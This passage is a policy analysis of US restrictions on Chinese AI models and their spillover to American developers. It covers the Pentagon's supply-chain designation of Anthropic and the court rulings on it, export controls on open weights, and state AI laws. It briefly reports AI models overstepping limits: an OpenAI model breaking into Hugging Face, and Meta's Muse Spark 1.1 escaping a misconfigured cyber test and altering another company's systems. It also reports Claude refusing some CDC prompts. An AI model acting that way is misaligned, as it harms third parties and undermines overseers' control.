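The vague word "material" would protect only some suppliers of distilled models. In *Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that what a company actually believed about a rule matters, even if a lawyer can later find a reasonable reading that fits its conduct. A lab that called its model "basically a Kimi distillation" in internal emails would have trouble convincing a court that it thought Kimi's contribution was immaterial.

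### What companies have done so far

No American company seems to have said publicly that it dropped a Chinese model to comply with these rules. The best-known announcements are from Coinbase and Lindy, which promoted their use of Chinese models to cut costs. Zhou predicts a chilling effect among federal suppliers, defense contractors and regulated industries.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence of what contractors are doing. A contractor has no reason to announce that it has removed DeepSeek from a defense project, and federal law does not yet require anyone to remove Kimi or Qwen. A small company might also drop a Chinese model for all its customers because running and testing two versions costs too much. The restrictions would then affect commercial products that no statute covers, but the company's own account would probably be the only evidence.

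### Users or developers

Existing federal law mostly burdens companies as government suppliers. A defense contractor must keep DeepSeek out of its contract work, and a software company that builds on DeepSeek loses civilian agencies as customers. These spillovers are direct but narrow. Airbnb, for example, can run Qwen for its guests without considering these rules.

Section 1651 would extend the bans' side effects to American developers. It would ban some models because of how an American company had trained them, and it would give that company a legal label that Congress designed for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Startups and open-weight developers would be the most exposed, since many build on Chinese weights or train on Chinese models' answers. OpenAI and Anthropic can train on answers from their own stronger models, so they would probably have little to remove.

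Supporters could reply that a company can keep its defense customers by choosing a base model other than Kimi. That is a fair answer for the Ohio company, which knew what it was downloading, but it is less convincing for a lab that trained its own weights and used Chinese answers for a small part of the work, because the bill does not define how much is too much. If negotiators removed distillation and the label for makers of derivatives from the final text, section 1651 would be much closer to an ordinary rule about what the Pentagon and its contractors may use.

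## The use of supply-chain law against Anthropic

In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk," excluding it from Pentagon contracts, because of a dispute over how the military could use its Claude models. He relied on two laws that Congress had passed mainly with foreign adversaries in mind, and in September a federal appeals court upheld his use of one of them. The case is the clearest example so far of officials using a power meant for foreign threats against an American AI developer. By contrast, an American company can avoid the bans on Chinese AI by not using Chinese models.

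### The two laws

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in the defense act for fiscal 2011. It worried that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had exposed military networks to attack, according to a Senate report quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Section 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." such a system. The law does not define "adversary", but the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

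The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the act behind the DHS order on DeepSeek. But § 4713 lets an agency head act without a recommendation from the interagency council. It also defines risk more loosely, as the risk that "any person" may subvert a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
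| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense and the heads of the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| What it covers | Technology for national security systems | Information technology in general |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | 30 days to respond, which the agency can delay in urgent cases |
| Where to challenge it | Ordinary federal courts | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

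Under both laws, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The official must also notify Congress.

Officials had rarely used either law publicly. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that the Pentagon had never publicly designated a company under section 3252. Officials had publicly used the 2018 act only once, in 2025, against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and that action affected only intelligence contracts. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label.

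### From contract talks to a designation

Before the dispute, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

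Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

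Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the justification afterwards in a four-page memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that its terms amounted to an "operational veto", and that it had become hostile in the press. He later added that Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei that the two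 sides were "very close" to a deal.

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. Trade associations told the California court that contractors had no clear guidance on products that contained work done with Claude. Contractors would face a similar tracing problem under section 1651 of the Senate defense bill.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order and the section 3252 designation on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims.

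Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had also worked with Anthropic under the same restrictions for two years without recording any supply-chain concern.

She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond first. For this finding she relied partly on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that had challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a Chinese military company.

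Lin ruled that section 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She did not say that an American company could never be an adversary. But the government had shown no reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, and it did not challenge Anthropic's evidence that the company could not alter or shut down a model already deployed on Pentagon systems. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

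The Pentagon had also broken the procedural rules. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, defended the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do. Keeping Claude out of contractors' work is harder, because the ordinary rule Lin pointed to against subcontracting with debarred companies exempts off-the-shelf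 commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude.

### The appeals court ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military AI purchases during a war.

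On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The majority and the dissent disagreed about whether section 4713 requires bad intent. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, quotes both sides. The majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", neither of which requires malice or secrecy. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", so an open refusal to allow certain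 uses could count as a supply-chain risk.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on the same rules of interpretation and on the law's legislative history. She concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

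The text gives each side some support. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the words before it, which favours Henderson because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". But the list also includes "extract data", which a company can do openly and without malice, and Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

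The two judges in the majority had also shown concern about AI in general. At the May hearing, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) points out that opacity is not unique to Claude. The government's lawyer emphasized trust more and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". If opacity were enough, the Pentagon could exclude any large language model, so the argument has to depend in large part on distrust of Anthropic.

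Both courts could be right about the statutes, because the definitions differ, but their constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution. The courts reviewed different orders, but both orders arose from the same dispute within a few days of each other.

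On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would grant the rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

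For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. The California ruling protects Anthropic's business with most civilian agencies.

### What the case shows about spillover

The designation is strong evidence that officials can use a power meant for foreign threats against an American developer. Hegseth used such a power against Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit accepted his reading of section 4713. The California ruling is evidence against this, but it interprets only section 3252.

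The case does not show that the bans on Chinese AI led to the action against Anthropic. Hegseth relied on two laws that Congress passed years before DeepSeek released R1. Section 1532, the Pentagon's DeepSeek ban, was less than three months old when he acted, and it would not have covered Anthropic. Without a ban on DeepSeek, he would still have had the same dispute with Anthropic and the same two laws to use.

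DHS signed its DeepSeek order in July, four months after the Pentagon used the 2018 act against Anthropic, so the designation cannot have been based on that order. The earlier bans might still have made officials more used to treating an AI model as a supply-chain problem, but the reasons Lin quotes from Michael's memo concern Anthropic's contract terms and public statements, not China.

The case is also poor evidence that restrictions on Chinese models lead to safety regulation in the United States. A safety law would require a developer to test its models or limit dangerous uses, but the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to remove limits the company had chosen for itself. A lab that fears the same treatment has a reason to loosen its terms for military use.

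How easily officials can use a power against American companies depends heavily on its wording. Section 4713 applies to "any person". Commerce's supply-chain power requires a link to a foreign adversary, as would the council's list of AI under the No Adversarial AI Act, so officials would find it much harder to use either against a company like Anthropic. The general wording of the 2018 act probably creates a greater risk for American labs than a ban that names DeepSeek.

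### What the ruling allows against other developers

If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon could use section 4713 against another American developer that limits military use of its models. For example, if OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon let the company block certain requests, a later Secretary could find the blocks unreasonable. OpenAI's good intentions would not be a defense, because the majority considered a company's actions, not its motive.

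Removing the limits might not fully protect a developer either. In the California case, government lawyers said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the government's actions just by accepting the terms. The Pentagon could make a similar argument about any developer it distrusted.

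Releasing a model's weights may not protect its developer from a similar designation. The Pentagon can run open weights itself, and the developer cannot withdraw them, but Anthropic's designation survived even though the company could not access Claude on the Pentagon's systems. An open model's licence can also forbid military uses, and the Pentagon could object to those terms as it objected to Anthropic's.

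Civilian agencies have the same power under section 4713. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Under the majority's reading, a health secretary might treat refusals like these as a supply-chain risk if the developer would not fix them. The secretary would still have to explain why the agency couldn't buy another model instead.

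The power covers only government purchasing, so it does not stop private companies from using Claude or let the Pentagon forbid contractors to use Claude in purely commercial work. The Secretary must still make the written findings, and a designated company can go to court. But challenges to a section 4713 designation go to the D.C. Circuit, where judges must follow the September ruling unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. A future Secretary could therefore avoid much of the California ruling by using section 4713 instead of section 3252.

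## Whether limits on open weights could extend to American models

In early December 2026, no federal or state law appeared to require an American developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Opponents of restrictions on Chinese models fear this will change, because an official who wants to restrict Kimi for its hacking ability could make the same argument against a model from Amazon or Meta. But most of the powers that officials have considered using against Chinese models require a link to a foreign country. The main exception is export-control law, and policymakers in Washington were debating whether to use it on American models before anyone had banned DeepSeek.

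### Proposals and rules before DeepSeek R1

In May 2024 Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced the *ENFORCE Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), a bill to give the Commerce Department clear power over exports of AI models. The bill defined these models by their capabilities, such as helping people make weapons of mass destruction, exploiting software flaws automatically or evading human control through deception. It included models whose safeguards blocked these abilities and models that someone could foreseeably modify to have them. Any highly capable open-weight model would probably meet that test, because users can remove its refusals and train it further.

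The bill would have let the president require Americans to get a licence before exporting such a model, even if the existing export rules did not cover it. Those rules normally exclude anything a developer has published, so the bill could have allowed controls on published weights. But in remarks released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McCaul told members that the bill would let Commerce control closed systems without affecting open-source models. The text he introduced had no exemption for open-source models, although the committee amended it before approving it 43–3, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a replacement.

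In July 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time" (NTIA, 2024). In its report, written in response to an executive order from President Biden, the agency considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or simply accepting and promoting them. It chose monitoring, and recommended that the government collect evidence and keep the capacity to respond quickly to specific risks.

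President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and his administration has promoted open models more actively than Biden's did. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, contrasted this policy with the previous year's debate over a ban on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The government still monitors open models, but the best-known tests it has published are of Chinese models. Its voluntary review of new models reportedly exempts American open models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

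The third measure was a binding rule, which Commerce published five days before DeepSeek released R1. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau, which runs Commerce's export controls, would normally have refused a licence unless the weights were going to one of 18 close allies and partners. Open weights needed no licence. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one customer in India, but not to publish them worldwide.

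Some of the bureau's reasons for exempting open models were temporary. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also decided that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks, since small companies could build on them and independent researchers could study their safety.

The rule also required no licence for a closed model that was less capable than the best open model, because an adversary would have no reason to steal it. A strong open release from Moonshot would therefore have loosened the controls on weaker American closed models.

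The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, but it did not formally remove most of it until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it had never enforced the old rule. The new rule concerns chips and does not limit publishing weights. It also deletes the export classification that the diffusion rule had created for weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

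The 2024 debate over open weights makes it harder to prove that measures against China led to limits on American models. If Congress or Commerce limited American weights in 2027, the idea could have come from that debate instead.

### Commerce's supply-chain power

Commerce could not use its supply-chain power to stop Amazon from publishing a model it had developed entirely in the United States, because the power requires a link to a foreign adversary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, adds that the executive order behind the power was designed for imports, so it is a poor basis for controlling what American companies send abroad.

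An American model built on Chinese weights is a more difficult case. Commerce's connected-car rule already makes American carmakers check their suppliers, and a similar AI rule could require an American developer to stop distributing a fine-tuned version of Qwen. Such a rule would be much harder to apply to a model trained from scratch on a few of Qwen's answers, since no Chinese company would have supplied the weights. Congress could make that easier by giving Commerce a definition of derivative models like the one in section 1651 of the Senate defense bill.

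### Export controls on publication

Of the government's existing powers, export controls could most easily affect an American developer. On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for something the general rules may not restrict. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The order covered every foreign national, including those in the United States.

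Harvard Law Review considers the legal basis for Commerce's order uncertain. To issue it, Commerce had to treat a foreigner's use of Claude as an export, although the user receives only an answer, not the weights. In 2016, the department said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. A company that sued on June 23 argued that neither the statute nor Commerce's rules support the order.

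Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30. Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the bureau's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would give federal authorities early access to its frontier models for testing (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The order lasted less than three weeks, but it showed that Commerce could disrupt an American company's business before a court had ruled on its authority.

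With published weights, Commerce would have a stronger argument that an export had taken place, because a foreigner who downloads them gets the whole model. The harder problem would be that its own regulations exempt published material from the export rules. That exemption generally covers software and technology that anyone can get without restriction, including from a public website.

If Commerce sent Amazon a letter the day before Amazon planned to publish a new version of Ergo, Commerce could argue that the weights were still private and that putting them on a public website would export them. Amazon could reply that unrestricted posting counts as publication under the regulations. Amazon would probably have the better argument, but it might still postpone the release rather than risk criminal charges.

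Commerce could also narrow the exemption. It already excludes certain files that tell a 3D printer or milling machine how to make a gun, which remain under export control even when someone posts them online. Weights are also data that a machine uses to do something potentially dangerous. Commerce could probably write a similar exception for highly capable models without waiting for Congress, and it could act quickly. Its November chip rule took effect three days after the department filed it for public inspection, before the comment period.

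A limit on an American open-weight model would work only before the developer published the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a September analysis on the legal site Lawfare, that developers lose control after publication and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For an American developer, the obvious chokepoint is its own decision to release the weights. The Commerce Department could require a licence for the release, or restrict later versions and technical help to foreign users.

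A licensing rule could in theory let Americans download a model's weights while blocking foreigners. Just Security points out that developers would then have to check who their users were, which would end open access. One approved user could also defeat the rule by posting a copy anonymously. In practice, a developer that needed a licence for foreign downloads would probably keep the model closed.

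The quickest way to limit a release might be an informal request. An official could, for example, ask Meta to delay publishing a model and mention the June letter. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the administration's review of closed models is voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or another intervention. The same threat could work on developers of open-weight models, possibly without the public ever learning of it.

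### Emergency powers and government contracts

The president's emergency economic powers under IEEPA are poorly suited to restricting American weights. The law requires a threat that comes largely from abroad and, usually, a foreign interest in the property. If Meta publishes a model it made in California, no foreign company owns the weights. The government could instead try to restrict downloads by foreign users.

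A limit on American open weights imposed under IEEPA would face the law's exemption for informational materials. The Treasury Department has generally applied this exemption to works that already exist. Finished weights fit that description better than a chatbot's answer, which does not exist until someone asks a question. The company that sued over the Anthropic order has argued that Claude and its outputs are informational materials. If a court agreed, the case for exempting published weights would be even stronger.

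IEEPA's exemption for informational material does not protect Americans from every export control, because the 2018 export-control law, which Commerce cited in its letter to Anthropic, has no equivalent. The exemption also leaves out some material controlled under an older export law. The ENFORCE Act would have updated that exception to refer to the 2018 law, allowing the president to use IEEPA against some export-controlled weights even if a court considered them informational material.

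Procurement rules can apply to any American developer that wants government business. An agency could refuse to buy models with public weights, or buy only versions that meet a security standard. After the September ruling against Anthropic, the Pentagon could also try to use section 4713. But these powers govern only what agencies and their contractors use, so Amazon, for example, could still publish a model even if doing so lost it a government sale.

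An agency might go further and refuse to deal with any company that publishes powerful weights, even if the company does so only in its commercial business. This could influence Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all want federal contracts, but a startup with no government customers could ignore it. Companies could also challenge the policy on constitutional grounds if weights count as speech. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make groups adopt a policy against prostitution in order to receive AIDS funding, partly because the condition affected their speech outside the funded programme.

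### Are model weights speech?

The best precedents for publishing weights come from the 1990s, when the government used export rules to limit the spread of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, and officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel sided with him. It treated his source code as expression and objected that officials could refuse a licence without clear standards, firm deadlines or proper review by a court. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, so the panel's opinion no longer counted as precedent, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided.

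A second case left a more lasting precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that courts must also weigh the government's interest in what the code can do, so the ruling did not give Junger an unlimited right to publish software.

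EFF, the digital rights group that supported Bernstein's case, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same speech concerns as the old limits on encryption. According to Lawfare, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and other groups similarly warned Commerce in 2024 that export controls on published weights could hinder scientific dialogue. Another Lawfare article goes further and treats language models as close to pure speech, because developers make them from human expression. On that view, courts should apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass.

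The main objection is that people can read source code but not weights. A programmer who reads Bernstein's program can learn how his encryption works and suggest an improvement, but a reader learns almost nothing from a model's billions of numbers until a computer runs them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein made this argument against the groups' 2024 comment, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

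Researchers do study weights, however, and exchange them to test each other's findings, so it is hard to say that publishing weights never communicates anything. But a researcher could describe most findings without giving everyone a working copy of the model, so the speech argument is stronger for a paper about Ergo than for Ergo itself. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional but rejects the claim that safety laws in general are.

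A court that gave weights some protection would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as courts have done with other software that both communicates and performs a function. The government would need an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it could not restrict much more speech than necessary. A limit on models that had helped testers design a biological weapon might well pass that test. A requirement to license every large model, with no deadline for a decision, would have much the same faults as the rules Bernstein challenged.

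Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. For example, Congress could set a short deadline for licensing decisions, require the agency to explain refusals, and give developers a quick appeal to a judge. These protections would put little burden on the government, and the whole system would not depend on an unsettled question.

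A court ruling that upheld a ban on Chinese weights might not help the government restrict American ones. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court relied heavily on a foreign adversary's ability to collect Americans' data through the company, a concern that would not apply to a model made by Meta. Officials would find it even harder to justify restricting an American model for its political slant, since the Court ruled in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive even foreign communist propaganda through the mail. Hacking ability would be the easiest reason to apply to American models, because it has nothing to do with a developer's nationality or opinions.

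### Bills and state laws on American weights

Congress could settle most questions about authority by passing a new statute, which would leave mainly constitutional questions. Several proposals would cover American models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the clearest example because its testing requirement extends to open-source releases. The FRONTIER Act is milder because it would not require official approval for a release.

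In July 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the final text covered open models, a power to block releases would be far more useful for controlling open weights than a power to shut models down.

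California and New York have come close to limiting model releases. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing certain large models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, instead requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

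None of these measures depends on a model being Chinese, so a limit on American weights under any of them would not be spillover.

### Pressure for and against a limit

The strongest pressure for a limit comes from the growing hacking ability of open models. The Commerce Department exempted open weights in January 2025 partly because they were weaker than closed ones. They still are, but the UK's AI Security Institute now estimates that they trail by months in cyber ability, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. An American company could soon publish an open model with similar abilities.

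Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 may provide an early test case. During a cybersecurity test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly, and it altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 from the testing that applies to 1.1 just because Meta will let people download it. That argument is sound for testing, but it leaves open what the government should do if the model fails.

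Some arguments against open weights are about economics rather than security. OpenAI's Dean Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that generally opposes heavy regulation, replied that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. It favors a mix of open and closed models. If officials accepted Ball's argument, they would have as much reason to restrict Meta's weights as Moonshot's. But the argument is a weak basis for a legal limit, since the government does not normally stop a company from giving something away because a rival would earn less.

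For now, there is more pressure against limiting American open models than for it. The administration and many in Congress, including supporters of restrictions on Chinese models, want more American open models. The July letter also showed that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta can organise quickly.

Outside groups have begun to propose legal protection for American open weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls for a safe harbor, which would shield people from liability if they meet set conditions. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) urges the government to make safer open models a national priority so that China does not dominate the field. Both proposals would make a general limit harder to pass, though a safe harbor with demanding safety conditions could discourage some releases.

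Competition from China also makes a limit less useful. If Washington stopped Amazon from publishing its best model, developers in India or Brazil could build on Kimi instead. Just Security argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI when developers around the world build on open releases. This is a good argument against a limit meant to preserve America's lead, but a less convincing one against a limit meant to prevent biological weapons, because even a few months' delay might give governments time to prepare.

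A ban on Chinese weights could make limits on American open models either less or more likely. It would make American companies more dependent on those models, which would give officials another reason not to limit them. But it would also remove one objection to limiting them, that American businesses would switch to Kimi. The first effect will probably matter more while American open models are scarce. It could fade as they become more capable, especially if investigators traced a serious attack to one of them.

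## Whether action on China has replaced rules for American labs

On January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI. That order had required American developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. The Republican platform had promised the revocation six months earlier, and no state had banned DeepSeek when Trump carried it out. Action on China therefore can't have caused the largest loss of federal rules for American labs. If restrictions on Chinese models have replaced domestic rules, they did so later, by leading legislators or officials to do less about American labs than they otherwise would have.

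### State bans and state AI laws

At least ten states have banned DeepSeek from government devices, and three have passed bills on the safety of frontier models. New York is the only state known to have done both.

| State | Party control | Action on DeepSeek | Rules for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Democratic | Ban, February 2025 | RAISE Act, signed December 2025 |
| Texas | Republican | Ban, January 2025, widened a year later | Narrow AI law, signed June 2025 |
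| Virginia | Republican governor and Democratic legislature in 2025 | Ban, February 2025 | Bill on high-risk AI, vetoed March 2025 |
| California | Democratic | None on the published lists | SB 1047, vetoed 2024; SB 53, signed September 2025 |
| Illinois | Democratic | None on the published lists | Frontier safety bill, passed spring 2026 |
| Kansas | Democratic governor, Republican legislature | Statute, 2025 | No frontier law by June 2026 |
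| Tennessee, Alabama, Iowa, South Dakota, Arkansas, Georgia | Republican | Bans | No frontier law by June 2026 |

The last column relies partly on DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), which counted three state frontier-developer laws that Congress might override. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Illinois had joined the states with such laws only weeks before.

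Virginia comes closest to showing action on China replacing rules for American labs. Governor Glenn Youngkin banned DeepSeek on February 11, 2025 and vetoed an AI bill on March 24. But the bill dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, which has little to do with the dangers people see in DeepSeek. In his veto message, Youngkin said the bill would burden small companies and drive away investment, and that existing laws already protected consumers. He did not offer the DeepSeek ban as an alternative. Youngkin, a Republican who disliked business regulation, would probably have vetoed the Democratic legislature's bill anyway.

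Texas also did less than some legislators had wanted. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed a broad bill in December 2024 with duties for developers and users of high-risk AI. In March 2025, six weeks after the state's DeepSeek ban, he replaced it with a much narrower one, which became law in June. The law forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, for example, but it does not require frontier labs to test their models. Pressure to narrow the bill predated the ban, since critics had been attacking Capriglione's draft as too burdensome since late 2024, before R1 was released.

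New York is the clearest example of a state that acted against Chinese AI and still regulated American labs. Governor Kathy Hochul banned DeepSeek in February 2025 and signed the RAISE Act ten months later. The act requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California's SB 53 usually allows 15 days. Before signing the bill, Hochul weakened it to bring it closer to the law in California, which had no known statewide ban on DeepSeek.

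Across the country, a bill's content seems to have mattered more to whether it became law than whether the state had acted on DeepSeek. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers the period up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. California fits this pattern. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four months before R1 came out and signed the milder SB 53 a year after the veto.

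Party control explains much of the rest. All three states with frontier bills had Democratic governors and legislatures, while most of the states with bans had Republican ones. But party control doesn't explain Virginia, which was not among DLA Piper's three states in June even though Democrats had controlled its government since January 2026.

A device ban is also so easy to adopt that we can infer little from it about what else a state would have done. Hardly anyone in Tennessee loses money if state employees can't use DeepSeek. A law on frontier developers needs a majority in two chambers and has to pass despite lobbying by some of the richest companies in the world. Many states would have passed a device ban but no law on frontier developers even if nobody had seen any connection between them.

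One of the ten states known to have banned DeepSeek (10%) has passed a frontier bill, compared with two of the other forty (5%). These numbers are far too small to show that bans encourage domestic rules, but they don't support the idea that bans prevent them.

Some politicians have proposed restrictions on Chinese AI together with rules for American labs. In December 2025 Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, announced a package that would bar state and local agencies from using DeepSeek and other Chinese AI tools. It would also let parents monitor their children's conversations with chatbots, a rule that would mostly affect American companies.

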